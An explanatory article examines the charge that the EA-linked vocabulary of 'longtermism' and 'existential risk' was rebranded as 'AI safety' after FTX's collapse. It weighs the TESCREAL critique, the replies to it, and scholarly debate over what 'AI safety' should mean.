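# The charge that "AI safety" was a rebrand after the FTX collapse

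## The terms, the FTX collapse and what the charge claims

Several groups of critics use the word "rebrand" for a change in how people worried about advanced artificial intelligence describe their work. The critics say that many of these people spoke of "longtermism" and "existential risk" until November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt amid suspicions of fraud, and of "catastrophic risk" and "AI safety" afterwards. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a celebrated donor to the movement that used the earlier terms. According to the critics, the ideas, the people and the money stayed the same, and only the name changed, because the old one had become an embarrassment. The critics range from scholars of AI ethics to journalists to political opponents of AI regulation, and they do not all make the same accusation.

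### The vocabulary

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to try to do the most good per unit of money or time. In *Defining Effective Altruism*, William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded the movement, proposed defining it as research into how to maximise the good with given resources, and the use of the findings to improve the world. He tentatively took "the good" to mean wellbeing, counted impartially, and wanted a definition that people with many different moral views could accept.

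Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. A stronger version makes it the most important priority of all. MacAskill coined the word in 2017, but the outlook is older. Émile Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to the movement and now attacks it, remarked in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that there were longtermists before the word existed, namely people who worked on reducing existential risk. (Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru count longtermism among the seven ideologies of a bundle they call TESCREAL.)

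An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept, and his *Existential Risks* (2002) defines it by an outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His later paper *Existential Risk* narrows the second part of that definition to potential for "desirable" development, so deciding whether a disaster is existential can require judging which futures are worth having. Catastrophic risk is a looser term for a risk of very large harm that need not threaten extinction. Authors and laws set different thresholds for it.

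A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity, roughly 800 million people, would be a catastrophe on any definition. But the survivors would keep most of their farms, libraries and governments, and after some generations the population could pass its old level. Bostrom called such disasters "endurable", and added that this does not make them acceptable or minor. A pathogen that killed everyone, or left a few survivors who could never rebuild, would be an existential disaster. Because the classification depends on humanity's eventual fate and not on the death toll along the way, even the smaller pandemic could become an existential disaster if it set off a war that killed everyone else.

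How much the distinction matters depends on whose lives count. If only people now alive count, extinction is about ten times as bad as the pandemic, because it would kill eight billion people rather than 800 million. Suppose a trillion people who would otherwise have lived later also count, and each life that never happens is a loss equal to a death, which is a contested assumption. Extinction is then more than 1,200 times as bad. This is why longtermists have cared so much about the difference between extinction and a very large disaster that humanity survives.

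Longtermism and concern about existential risk don't always go together. Someone who thinks extinction is fairly likely this century has reason enough to work against it for the sake of people already alive, and a longtermist might ignore extinction and try to improve political institutions for the centuries ahead. A researcher who stops using the word "longtermism" but keeps working to prevent extinction has therefore not contradicted herself. "Catastrophic risk" covers existential risks as well as lesser ones, so if she switches to that phrase, you can't tell from the switch alone whether her concerns have broadened or stayed the same.

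AI safety is work to prevent harm from AI systems, though people disagree about whether that means all harm or mainly catastrophic harm. AI ethics is research on the present social harms of AI, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploited labour. AI ethics research typically covers cases like a lending system that turns down black applicants, while AI safety research typically covers cases like a chatbot that helps someone design a pathogen. If "safety" covers all harm, both systems are unsafe.

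EA and AI safety overlap but are not the same. Zachary Robinson heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that promotes the movement. He told AFP in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis of any cause, but that global health and development has received much more money for many years. He has an interest in saying so, but his claim about spending can be checked against grant records.

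### Bankman-Fried and the Future Fund

Bankman-Fried often told journalists that he went into finance because of "earning to give", the EA idea that a person may do the most good by taking a lucrative job and donating the income. According to Vice, MacAskill had pitched EA to him after a talk at MIT. Bankman-Fried later worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, then founded the trading firm Alameda Research and, in 2019, FTX. Kahn (2022) reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* that Bankman-Fried's fortune had at one point exceeded $22 billion and that he had committed to giving all of it away.

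The FTX Future Fund, the most relevant part of this giving, opened in February 2022 to support projects that would improve humanity's long-term prospects. It was longtermist by design, and MacAskill advised it. It planned to give at least $100 million in its first year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion. Kahn reported that, by the fund's own count, it had awarded $160 million by 1 September 2022. The awards included $10 million to a start-up working on a universal COVID-19 vaccine, $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, and $15 million to Longview, which listed both MacAskill and the fund's chief executive, Nick Beckstead, as advisers.

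The entry *Future Fund* on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, gives a lower total of around $100 million in grants made. That figure may count only money paid, since the fund collapsed with many promised grants still unpaid. The $160 million figure is better supported as the total awarded.

FTX and Alameda filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. The Future Fund's team resigned the same week, on Thursday 10 November according to *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022). The team wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants.

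FTX falsely told customers that it kept their deposits safe and separate. Bankman-Fried had the exchange's code altered so that Alameda could withdraw almost without limit, and he spent customers' money on investments, property, political donations and repaying Alameda's loans. A jury convicted him on seven counts in November 2023, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. The prosecutor said he stole over $8 billion from customers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced to 25 Years*. An appeals court upheld the conviction on 12 June 2026, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). He has since petitioned the Supreme Court, arguing among other things that the trial court wrongly excluded evidence that FTX held enough assets to repay its customers,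 according to The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction* (2026).

### Why the words suffered with the man

Donors fairly often commit crimes without discrediting the language of the charities they supported, but Bankman-Fried had explained his whole career in EA's terms, and the movement's leaders had vouched for him. Within days, MacAskill wrote that FTX's goodwill came partly from its association with ideas he had spent his career promoting, and added, "If that goodwill laundered fraud, I am ashamed." Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder and another large EA donor, was harsher, writing that EA had either encouraged the unethical behaviour or supplied a convenient rationalisation for it, and that both were bad.

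A second reason is timing. "Longtermism" had been a term among philosophers and EA members for about five years when it made headlines twice in a few months, as The Conversation's *Longtermism* recounted in December 2022. The first time was in August, when MacAskill published a book on it, and the second was in November, when FTX collapsed. Many readers must have first heard of the word and the scandal at almost the same time.

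Critics also blamed longtermism itself, arguing that if trillions of future lives are at stake, cheating some customers today can seem justified. MacAskill replied that "a clear-thinking EA" should strongly oppose the view that ends justify means, and that he and others had written as much before the collapse. Bankman-Fried then made this defence harder. When the journalist Kelsey Piper asked him whether his talk of ethics had been mostly a front, he answered, in messages that Vice quoted, that a lot of it had been. His reply is evidence against the theory that longtermism drove him to fraud, because he would not have been acting on a principle he was faking, but it was still terrible publicity for everyone who used the same language sincerely.

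Four years later, AFP still described EA as "badly damaged" by the collapse. Reporters and critics tied the scandal to "effective altruism" and "longtermism" by name. It hurt the term "existential risk" only indirectly, because longtermists were known to worry about such risks. The claim that people dropped "existential risk" because of FTX therefore needs more evidence than the same claim about "longtermism".

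### The charge as an argument

Taken apart, the charge has four premises.

1. The wording claim: the public vocabulary changed after November 2022.
2. The continuity claim: the beliefs, priorities and funding behind the vocabulary stayed the same.
3. The motive claim: the wording changed because the old words had become a liability.
4. The concealment claim: speakers hid the motive or the underlying beliefs, and so misled their audiences.

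If the wording, continuity and motive claims all hold, the change was a rebrand. If the concealment claim also holds, the rebrand was evasive. Concealment does not follow from the other three claims. For example, a charity that changes its name after a scandal and says the scandal was the reason has rebranded without deceiving anyone. People can also hide their beliefs without changing the terms they use. Critics who have shown that a rebrand happened sometimes write as though they had also shown deception, and defenders sometimes think that disproving deception disproves the rebrand.

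The wording claim is the easiest to check because it concerns public text. One can count the terms in an organisation's mission statements, grant pages, job advertisements and speeches from before and after the collapse. The comparison has to follow the same organisation or speaker, because many people who had never called themselves longtermists began to talk about AI risk after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. These newcomers could shift the overall average even if nobody changed their vocabulary. If the old terms were already well in decline by 2021, that would also count against the critics, or at least against their dating of the change.

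Continuity of beliefs, of priorities and of funding each need separate evidence. For funding, the share of money that surviving donors gave to each cause is a better measure than the total, because the Future Fund's disappearance took a large sum out of the field regardless of what anyone believed. Research agendas and hiring show priorities. Beliefs are the hardest to establish, and the best evidence is what people wrote for insiders, or how they answered surveys, before and after the collapse. The claim of continuity fails if donors moved their money to different problems, or if people changed their minds about what AI might do. Unchanged grants would not settle the matter, since a donor can keep funding the same laboratory for a new reason.

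Timing is weak evidence of motive, because FTX went bankrupt in the same month that ChatGPT was released, and either event could have changed how people talked. After ChatGPT, politicians and reporters wanted to hear about AI, and "catastrophic" is plainer English than "existential". The two explanations predict somewhat different patterns. If the scandal drove the change, "longtermism" and "effective altruism" should have declined faster than "existential risk", and fastest among the groups closest to FTX. If the new audience drove it, all the jargon should have declined at about the same rate, mostly among people who dealt with governments and the press. Internal memos, communications advice, or testimony from the people who chose the words would be stronger evidence. Some of them probably had both reasons, in which case the useful question is whether they would have changed their wording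 if FTX had not failed.

Testing the concealment claim requires comparing what the same person tells insiders and outsiders. Silence alone does not prove concealment. A scientist who testifies about AI and biological weapons has no duty to state her views on the moral weight of future generations. Her silence is misleading if knowing those views would have changed how the audience judged her testimony and she had reason to think so. A public explanation of the new wording would refute the claim. Views published under the speaker's own name are weaker evidence against it, since a busy legislator may never look them up.

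### Changes that resemble a rebrand

A real change of scope can produce the same change in wording as a rebrand. For example, an institute that studied only extinction might take on election fraud and chatbot-assisted suicide, then change "existential" to "catastrophic" on its website because the old word no longer described half its projects. The wording claim would then be true, but the continuity claim would be false. The evidence that this was not a rebrand would be in the institute's budget and list of projects, not on its website.

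Coalition language presents a single policy in terms that people with different reasons for supporting it can accept. Take a bill that obliges AI companies to test whether their models help users to make pathogens. A longtermist supports it to protect the far future, while for a health minister the risk of a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity is reason enough. Both can honestly call the danger a "catastrophic risk". EA was interested in broad appeal before the scandal, since MacAskill had made acceptability to many moral views one of his aims in defining the movement. Coalition language differs from a rebrand in its motive, which is to bring in allies rather than to escape a stigma. A phrase can be both, as when the longtermist picks the broad one because the minister has read about FTX and would recoil from the narrow one. Whether that choice is also evasive depends on whether the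 minister would have cared about the longtermist's reasons.

Safetywashing means presenting other work as safety work. For example, a company trains its model to follow instructions more reliably, which makes for a better product, and announces the result as safety research. Critics of safetywashing object that the label is inaccurate. In the alleged rebrand, the label may well be accurate, because people who feared that AI would end humanity and now say they work on AI safety do work on preventing harm from AI. The two charges also require different evidence. To show safetywashing, a critic must examine whether the research reduces any danger or only makes the system more capable. A finding that a laboratory's safety papers mostly improve its products is useful for judging the laboratory, but it has no bearing on whether longtermists changed their vocabulary because of Bankman-Fried.

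## The TESCREAL version: a new name for an old ideology

Émile Torres and Timnit Gebru argue that "longtermism" was itself a new name for older beliefs, and that it belongs with six other ideologies that share members, donors, intellectual origins and an idea of utopia. If they are right, any longtermist who started talking about "AI safety" in 2022 was adding another label to a long series.

Gebru wanted to write about the influence of eugenics on the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could match or outdo people at almost any mental task. She approached Torres, who knew the movements from the inside. At a Truthdig live event in 2023, they recalled that they couldn't mention Nick Bostrom without stopping to list every movement he had belonged to, so they turned the initials into an acronym as shorthand. According to Torres's *The Acronym Behind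 Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a while. Gebru and Torres published their paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024.

### The seven ideologies and the case for a bundle

They define the seven roughly as follows.

- Transhumanism: people should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds so radically that they become "posthuman".
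- Extropianism: a libertarian form of transhumanism from the late 1980s, with a faith in limitless growth.
- Singularitarianism: an AI that improves itself will set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human minds far behind.
- Cosmism, in its modern form: our descendants should spread through space and re-engineer the universe.
- Rationalism: people can train themselves to reason better, an aim that brought together a community around the blog LessWrong.
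- Effective altruism: do the most good, by evidence and calculation.
- Longtermism: give the far future priority.

Four of the seven ideologies are transhumanist by definition. At the event Torres called extropianism the first organised transhumanist movement, singularitarianism a version of transhumanism, and cosmism "transhumanism on steroids". The links among these four are therefore unsurprising, but their connection to the last three needs an argument. Gebru conceded that the rationalist, EA and longtermist part does not have to be transhumanist. She saw a drive to maximise some kind of value in all seven. Torres agreed about the influence of utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, but added that you don't have to be a utilitarian to be a transhumanist, an effective altruist or even a longtermist.

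The case for treating these movements as one bundle rests mostly on history and sociology. Bostrom, the standard example, took part in the Extropian movement in the 1990s, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and helped to found longtermism. His Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford shared offices for years with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Gebru said that people in the different movements attend the same conferences. But Bostrom is about the best-connected person in these movements, so his biography is a poor guide to what less connected members believe.

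The donors overlap too. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a retelling of the *First Monday* paper, lists the main payments. Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to the Singularity Institute, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded, and invested early in the AI company DeepMind. Anthropic, which former OpenAI executives founded in 2021, raised $704 million within a year, including $500 million from FTX and Alameda. Money is better evidence than shared offices, because donors choose where it goes. But a gift to a non-profit is stronger evidence of a donor's convictions than a stake in a start-up, since the investor may only have wanted a return.

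Gebru and Torres also trace the ideology to eugenics, which they divide into two waves. First-wave eugenicists tried to change the population over many generations by getting the "fit" to have more children and the "unfit" to have fewer. Second-wave eugenicists look to genetic engineering and other new technologies, which might alter people within one generation. Transhumanism connects the two waves, because the biologist Julian Huxley, who championed the word in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Torres regards transhumanism as itself a form of eugenics, the "liberal" kind that leaves enhancement to individual choice, but expects that it would restrict freedom in practice.

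An ideology's ancestry proves little by itself. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a reading list from the institute that Gebru founded, includes an article on how eugenics shaped statistics, but people don't consider clinical trials eugenic because they use statistics. The descent matters if the objectionable parts survived, and the worst of those were coercion (California forcibly sterilised people from 1909 to 1979) and the ranking of human beings by supposed worth. Gebru and Torres offer little evidence of present-day coercion but more of ranking. Torres found messages from 1996 in which leading Extropians ranked races by intelligence. Prominent longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, whom Torres calls a noted racist. Carla Zoe Cremer, a former effective altruist, described an internal metric that subtracted points from a candidate with an IQ of 100 and awarded points only for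 IQs above 120. These findings are damaging to the people concerned, but they don't show whether a researcher who studies how to keep an AI system under control has inherited any such ranking.

The philosopher Alice Crary reached a similarly harsh verdict in *The Toxic Ideology of Longtermism* (2023), but her argument does not depend on longtermism's intellectual origins. She objected that longtermists discuss threats to humanity in the abstract, and so draw attention away from the social and economic arrangements that produce those threats.

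### A shared utopia, or the shared premises of a quarrel

The last ground is a shared picture of the future. According to Torres, people in the bundle imagine that humanity will become digital, colonise space and live more or less forever. They disagree about the odds that AGI will kill everyone first, which "doomers" such as Yudkowsky consider high and "accelerationists" consider low. Gebru and Torres call the utopia and the apocalypse two sides of the same coin, because people have used both to argue that the right group must build AGI.

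Ozy Brennan disputes the inference in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, which compares Yudkowsky, who wants an indefinite pause in AI research, with Andreessen, who thinks that advocates of delay have the blood of sick and starving people on their hands. The two men share some assumptions: human minds are not unique, AI will largely determine the future, and our descendants should spread to the stars. But Republicans and Democrats also share assumptions, including that citizens should choose their leaders by voting. Learning that both parties believe in liberal democracy would help someone who had never heard of elections, but it wouldn't help anyone predict how a senator will vote. Brennan grants that the acronym is useful to outsiders in this way, but complains that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding all of them.

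The complaint fits Torres's essays better than it fits the joint paper. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, reports Gebru and Torres's view that the ideologies drive the race even though not every participant shares them. That claim is about founders and funders, so Brennan's examples of mixed beliefs among ordinary members don't refute it. But for the same reason, Gebru and Torres can't use it to show what any particular researcher believes.

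How much people's concern about AI depends on the utopia is a separate dispute. Torres reconstructs the reasoning as follows. An effective altruist wants to help as many people as possible. By one estimate, the accessible universe could hold 10⁵⁸ future people, while about 1.3 billion people now live in multidimensional poverty. If a research project raised the chance of that future by one in 10⁴⁰, the expected gain would be 10¹⁸ lives, about 770 million times the number of people in poverty. AGI therefore takes priority over everything else, because it could either bring about that future or prevent it.

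Brennan answers that hardly anybody who works on AI risk reasons from such tiny chances. They generally expect advanced AI well before 2100 and consider the danger substantial, so Brennan thinks they disagree with Torres about a forecast and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". Whether Brennan is right depends on the forecast. A researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent expects 800 million deaths among people now alive, which justifies her work without counting future generations. A researcher who puts it at one in a million expects 8,000 deaths, and a decent road-safety programme might do as much good. The word "safety" would leave out the main reason for the work only in the second case, where the researcher has to appeal to future people.

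### Old names and new ones

Torres and Gebru expect labels to change while beliefs stay the same, and their history gives several examples. The British Eugenics Society became the Galton Institute and then the Adelphi Genetics Forum. Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association to give transhumanism a "more mature and academically respectable form", a phrase Globaia quotes. Torres also says there were longtermists before anyone coined the word, and gives their own work on existential risk in that community at the time as an example.

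On this view, a change of label is not evidence that beliefs have changed. That is hard to dispute, but a new label isn't evidence that beliefs stayed the same either, because institutions also rename themselves when they have changed their minds. Yudkowsky's own views changed considerably. He once looked forward to the singularity and set up an institute to bring it about, but, as Torres noted at the event, he grew more anxious about it in the early 2000s.

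Truthdig's *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century: New Names, Old Ideas* (2023), a series of articles curated by Torres, presents "longtermism" as one of the new names for old eugenic ideas. In the charge about FTX, "longtermism" is the old name and "AI safety" the new one. The series is therefore a precedent for that charge, and quoting its subtitle as evidence of what longtermists did after November 2022 is a misreading. The mistake is easy to make because the series began on 23 January 2023, about ten weeks after FTX went bankrupt.

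### What Torres documented before FTX failed

The best evidence that longtermists chose their words with the public in mind predates the collapse. Torres (2022) made this case in *Selling "longtermism"*, published in Salon on 10 September 2022, two months before the bankruptcy, when Bankman-Fried was still a billionaire funding longtermist projects. The argument therefore can't be a product of hindsight about FTX.

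Much of it is quotations from effective altruists about their own marketing. MacAskill recalled that around 2011 early members began to see the importance of good marketing and chose names more carefully. They voted for "effective altruism" over alternatives including "Effective Utilitarian Community" and "Big Visions Network". MacAskill also wrote that the careers charity 80,000 Hours had at first pushed earning to give "very heavily as a marketing strategy", partly because the controversy attracted the media, and that this emphasis may have been a mistake. A longtermist at the Future of Humanity Institute advised the movement to avoid needless controversy and to present itself as something that society obviously regards as good. The Centre for Effective Altruism had a long guide to answering journalists.

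Brennan replies that every social movement raises money, coaches people for interviews and tries not to put off potential supporters. That seems right as an answer to most of the list.

The definition of longtermism is a more awkward case, because MacAskill, a leader of the movement, preferred a definition that was weaker than the view he held. In a 2019 post on the EA Forum, he considered two versions. On the weaker one, a longtermist is particularly concerned that the long run goes well. On the stronger one, long-run outcomes are the thing we should be *most* concerned about. He first proposed the stronger version and thought it probably right. He then came out for the weaker one because much of the public, including policymakers and business leaders, found it attractive, and because longtermists would get most of what they wanted if people merely accepted the long run as one important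 priority.

Whether this was deceptive is less clear. Suppose a minister hears the weak definition, agrees with it and funds a pandemic early-warning system. She has funded what she meant to fund, and MacAskill's stronger belief makes the system no worse. But if she had asked him how to divide a budget between this year's hospital patients and the distant future, his stronger belief would have been highly relevant. MacAskill did publish his reasoning on a public forum, though Torres reasonably describes it as a place for effective altruists to talk to one another.

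Elsewhere in the article, Torres guesses at people's motives and mostly says that these are guesses. MacAskill's 2022 book hardly mentions "digital people", conscious beings who would live in computer simulations. MacAskill told a questioner on Reddit that he had wanted to discuss them and had run out of space, but Torres suspects he feared the idea would sound too weird. Torres also suspects that the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at one in six because those odds are alarming enough to attract funding without seeming hopeless. The article cites no document that supports either guess. The broadest accusation of insincerity comes from Simon Knutsson, a philosopher and critic of EA, who told Torres, without naming anyone in the quoted passage, that some people in these circles seem willing to say whatever serves their goals.

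This evidence makes the FTX charge's claim about motive more believable, since people who worried about "brand damage" in good times would surely have thought about it after the worst scandal in the movement's history. But it also makes a change in vocabulary weaker evidence of a response to the scandal. The movement had been adjusting its vocabulary to its audience for a decade, and it might well have done so again when ChatGPT brought a larger audience, even if FTX had not gone bankrupt.

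### What they say about "safety"

Gebru and Torres do object to the word "safety", but for a different reason. They argue that a system meant to do anything cannot be shown to be safe, because engineers test a product against a specified use and such a system has none. Their example is Galactica, which Meta advertised as able to summarise papers and solve mathematical problems, among other things. Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users had got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense. By this argument, a company that sets out to build AGI is doing something unsafe, even if its founders sincerely fear extinction.

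They then accuse such companies of using the safety label to present themselves as guardians of humanity's future while "creating unsafe products, centralizing power, and evading accountability", in a passage that Jaiswal summarises under the heading "co-opting safety". (Gebru also wrote an essay for *Wired* against effective altruism's "brand" of AI safety.) They allege that the companies want to escape responsibility for present harms, such as the treatment of Kenyan workers who labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for as little as $1.32 an hour. This accusation doesn't depend on FTX's collapse. It is also closer to a charge of safetywashing than of rebranding, because it concerns whether the companies' products are safe, not what their founders used to call themselves.

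At the live event, Gebru mentioned Bankman-Fried as a source of Anthropic's money but did not connect him with any change of vocabulary. Neither she nor Torres treated "catastrophic risk" as a disguise. Gebru herself used "global catastrophic risk" for the danger that billionaires are told they must save humanity from, and Truthdig's publisher introduced Torres as a scholar of global catastrophic risks. A critic who wants to apply the TESCREAL thesis to the years after 2022 therefore needs evidence that the vocabulary changed then and that the FTX scandal was the reason.

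### Whether the utopians speak for all longtermists

A common reply to Torres is that they mistake longtermism's techno-utopian strand for the whole. MacAskill spoke of "attacking a straw man" in an NPR interview that mentioned Torres's critiques. Torres answers by citing MacAskill's own work. In 2021, MacAskill and Hilary Greaves wrote that the Milky Way alone could hold about 10⁴⁵ digital people, and the larger that number, the stronger the case for longtermism. The digital people are therefore part of the argument for strong longtermism, even if MacAskill's popular book leaves them out.

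That answer works against MacAskill and Greaves, but less well against everyone who accepts the weak definition. Torres, too, cares about future generations, but distinguishes "long-term thinking" from longtermism by saying that only longtermists believe we have a duty to colonise space and create as many people as possible. At the event, Torres said that even moderate longtermists accept this duty. But the weak definition includes nothing about space or population size. Someone could consider it a key moral priority for governments to store nuclear waste safely for ten thousand years and have no view on colonising space.

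Some people inside the field also openly rejected the utopia. In 2021, Cremer, then at Bostrom's own institute, and the political scientist Luke Kemp published a critique of what they called the "techno-utopian approach" to existential risk. Their paper shows that people can worry about existential risk without accepting the rest of the bundle. But Cremer's account of how they were treated helps Torres's case. She reported that some senior scholars tried to prevent publication and told the pair in private that criticizing central figures in EA could lose them funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy, the largest EA grant-maker. If her account is accurate, opinion in the field was more varied than Torres suggests, but people with financial backing discouraged dissent.

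### What could count against continuity

Apparently, no change of words could count against the continuity claim as Torres and Gebru hold it. On their view, longtermists who keep the old vocabulary still hold the old beliefs, and those who drop it have found a new name for those beliefs. This looks like a serious defect, because a claim compatible with every possible observation gives no information about the world.

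Their best answer is that they never based the claim on vocabulary. The DAIR reading list quotes Torres's advice to "look under the hood" when hearing talk of existential risk from AGI. For the *First Monday* paper, they examined what leading figures had written, where the money came from and how the institutions were connected, all of which can change. People can also leave the ideology. Torres gave up longtermism after reading scholars who were not white men, finding the arguments from population ethics weaker than expected, and studying utopian movements that had turned violent. A donor would have left, on any reading of their theory, if she moved her grants from AGI to narrow systems with a defined purpose and no longer thought that creating trillions of extra people was a moral goal. So grant records and private convictions could refute the claim, and it is not a weakness that a revised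 mission statement can't.

The breadth of the bundle is still a problem. Because it includes both doomers and accelerationists, someone can reverse his position on the most important practical question and remain inside. A donor might have paid for research into halting AGI in 2021 and by 2025 be investing in a company that races to build it. His priorities would have changed about as much as they could, but Gebru and Torres would count him as the same sort of believer throughout, since he still expects a machine that brings either paradise or doom. That may be a reasonable way to write the history of an idea over 150 years, but it is far too coarse to test whether particular people kept the same beliefs and priorities between 2022 and 2026.

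Newcomers are a further problem for this account. Torres remembers that longtermists once struggled to interest Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, in the dangers of superintelligence. Gebru confirmed that Bengio "was not in that bundle". Both men now warn of those dangers, but they can't have renamed an old longtermist creed, because they had none. Gebru's explanation is that Bengio picked up something like a religion after talking to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and that Hinton's former student Ilya Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI. But Bengio might also have heard a good argument from Tegmark. To show that he adopted an ideology, a critic would have to show that the reasons he gives depend on cosmic population figures or a posthuman paradise, and not on what he thinks the machines will soon be able to do.

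## AI ethics scholars: who may speak for "safety"

Several scholars of AI ethics complain that the people who speak for "AI safety" mostly worry about catastrophes. Everybody wants AI to be safe, so these people seem to speak for everybody. When a government looks for safety experts, it finds researchers who can talk about engineered pathogens but may never have studied wrongful arrests or biased hiring software. On this version of the charge, a small field has taken over a word with a much wider meaning. A critic can make this objection without showing that Bengio or anyone else has adopted an ideology, and the field could have taken over the word even if FTX had not collapsed.

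### Gebru's essay in WIRED

Gebru (2022) made an early version of the complaint in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, which WIRED published on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Gebru described effective altruism (EA) as an overwhelmingly white and male movement, based largely in Oxford and Silicon Valley, whose influence had become alarming. She noted that reporters were already examining its ties to Bankman-Fried but had written less about its hold on AI research. In her view, EA was driving the field's agenda and had created a race to build harmful systems, "ironically in the name of 'AI safety'".

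Gebru's alternative focused on who controls a technology and who gains from it, and had little to do with better safety tests. She wanted readers to ask those questions and stop choosing between an imagined apocalypse and an imagined utopia. Her essay ends by comparing two organisations. Te Hiku Media built language technology to revive te reo Māori, under a data licence meant to ensure that Māori benefit first from their own data. Stability AI, she wrote, took artists' work without consent while claiming to build "AI for the people".

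Gebru used "brand" in her title to mean a variety of AI safety, though the word is easy to misread as an accusation of rebranding. She did not claim that effective altruists had adopted the phrase "AI safety" because of the scandal, but treated it as the established name of their work on AI. A movement could hardly have renamed that work and used the new name to redirect a research field in under three weeks, so the essay is better evidence that "AI safety" was already EA's term when FTX failed.

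### A community and its vocabulary

Gebru was writing from her own experience of Silicon Valley. In April 2024, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues published a more systematic account, *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, in the same journal as the TESCREAL paper. It studies the field as an "epistemic culture", a sociological term for how a group decides what counts as knowledge, which methods it trusts and how newcomers learn to argue. The paper traces the origins of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety, three ideas that had drawn several communities together. It then examines four places where members develop and spread these ideas: online community-building (career advice and web forums), forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions.

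They described AI safety practitioners as generally interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events". *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), which builds on this account, summarises it as describing researchers with a shared focus on long-term and catastrophic risk, shared methods and overlapping sources of funding. These researchers developed their field mainly outside universities and have their own terminology and canon.

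Career advice, forums and funding can spread a vocabulary without anybody planning it. Suppose a student reads that AI safety is among the most valuable careers open to her. She learns to discuss it on a forum, enters an essay competition and wins a grant from a foundation that also supports the career advice, the forum and the competition. By the time she publishes her first paper, she says "safety" because her colleagues, readers and funder do, and she may never have considered another term.

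A study of this kind can't establish motive, because shared forums and funders would produce a common vocabulary whether or not anyone wanted to escape a scandal. Ahmed and colleagues described one community in depth and did not examine parallel ones, so their study also can't show that AI safety researchers are more insular than AI ethics researchers, who have their own conferences and canons. It does give some support to the continuity claim, since it connects the present field to the ideas and funding networks of effective altruism.

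Few people seem to dispute that AI safety is insular. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly observes that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem. It adds that in doing so they shed academia's "baggage" and perhaps some of its strengths.

### Three meanings of "AI safety"

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, asked what the phrase ought to mean and compared three conceptions. On the broad conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. On the catastrophic conception, the field deals only or mainly with catastrophic harm from future systems. On the engineering conception, the field applies safety engineering methods to AI, such as listing hazards and estimating how likely each one is.

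Many researchers say they hold the broad conception of safety, but the catastrophic one guides their work. Philosophers call the concept people believe they are using "manifest" and the one that guides their decisions "operative". Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite an influential 2021 paper by researchers from Berkeley, Google and OpenAI, who defined machine-learning safety as making the technology more beneficial and then emphasized "long-term and long-tail risks". The first half of that definition would seem to include research on biased lending.

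Their argument for the broad conception goes as follows.

1. A good concept of AI safety should do two jobs. It should explain why the field's typical projects belong together, and it should help to reduce harm.
2. Most technical work in the field consists of experiments on existing models. A method for making a chatbot resist hostile users has no special connection to catastrophe. Language models produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, namely that the text they learned from contained both. The catastrophic conception therefore excludes much of the field's typical work for no good reason.
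3. The engineering conception also excludes too much. Philosophers who ask whether an intelligent agent would seek power are not doing engineering, and neither are lawyers who draft licensing rules for large models.
4. The broad conception explains what all these projects have in common: their aim is to prevent harm from AI. A still broader one would add projects with some other aim and lose that unity.
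5. On the second job, imagine a research community that chooses its projects and its political advisers solely by how much harm they are likely to prevent. A community that confined itself to catastrophes, or to engineering, would automatically put some useful projects and experts last, and so would probably prevent less harm.
6. The broad conception therefore does both jobs best.

They also argue that the catastrophic conception of safety leads to gatekeeping. Two researchers might run the same experiment on a present-day model and make the same discovery, but only one might write that the result will also hold for far more capable systems. Under the catastrophic conception, only that researcher's paper counts as safety research. In practice, the people who add such a claim are those who already accept the catastrophic conception.

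Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that researchers on social harms and researchers on catastrophic harms should publish in the same places, that governments should consult both groups, and that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. They answer the worry that work on catastrophes would suffer by arguing that it would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it prevented the most harm, though they suspect that other work prevents more.

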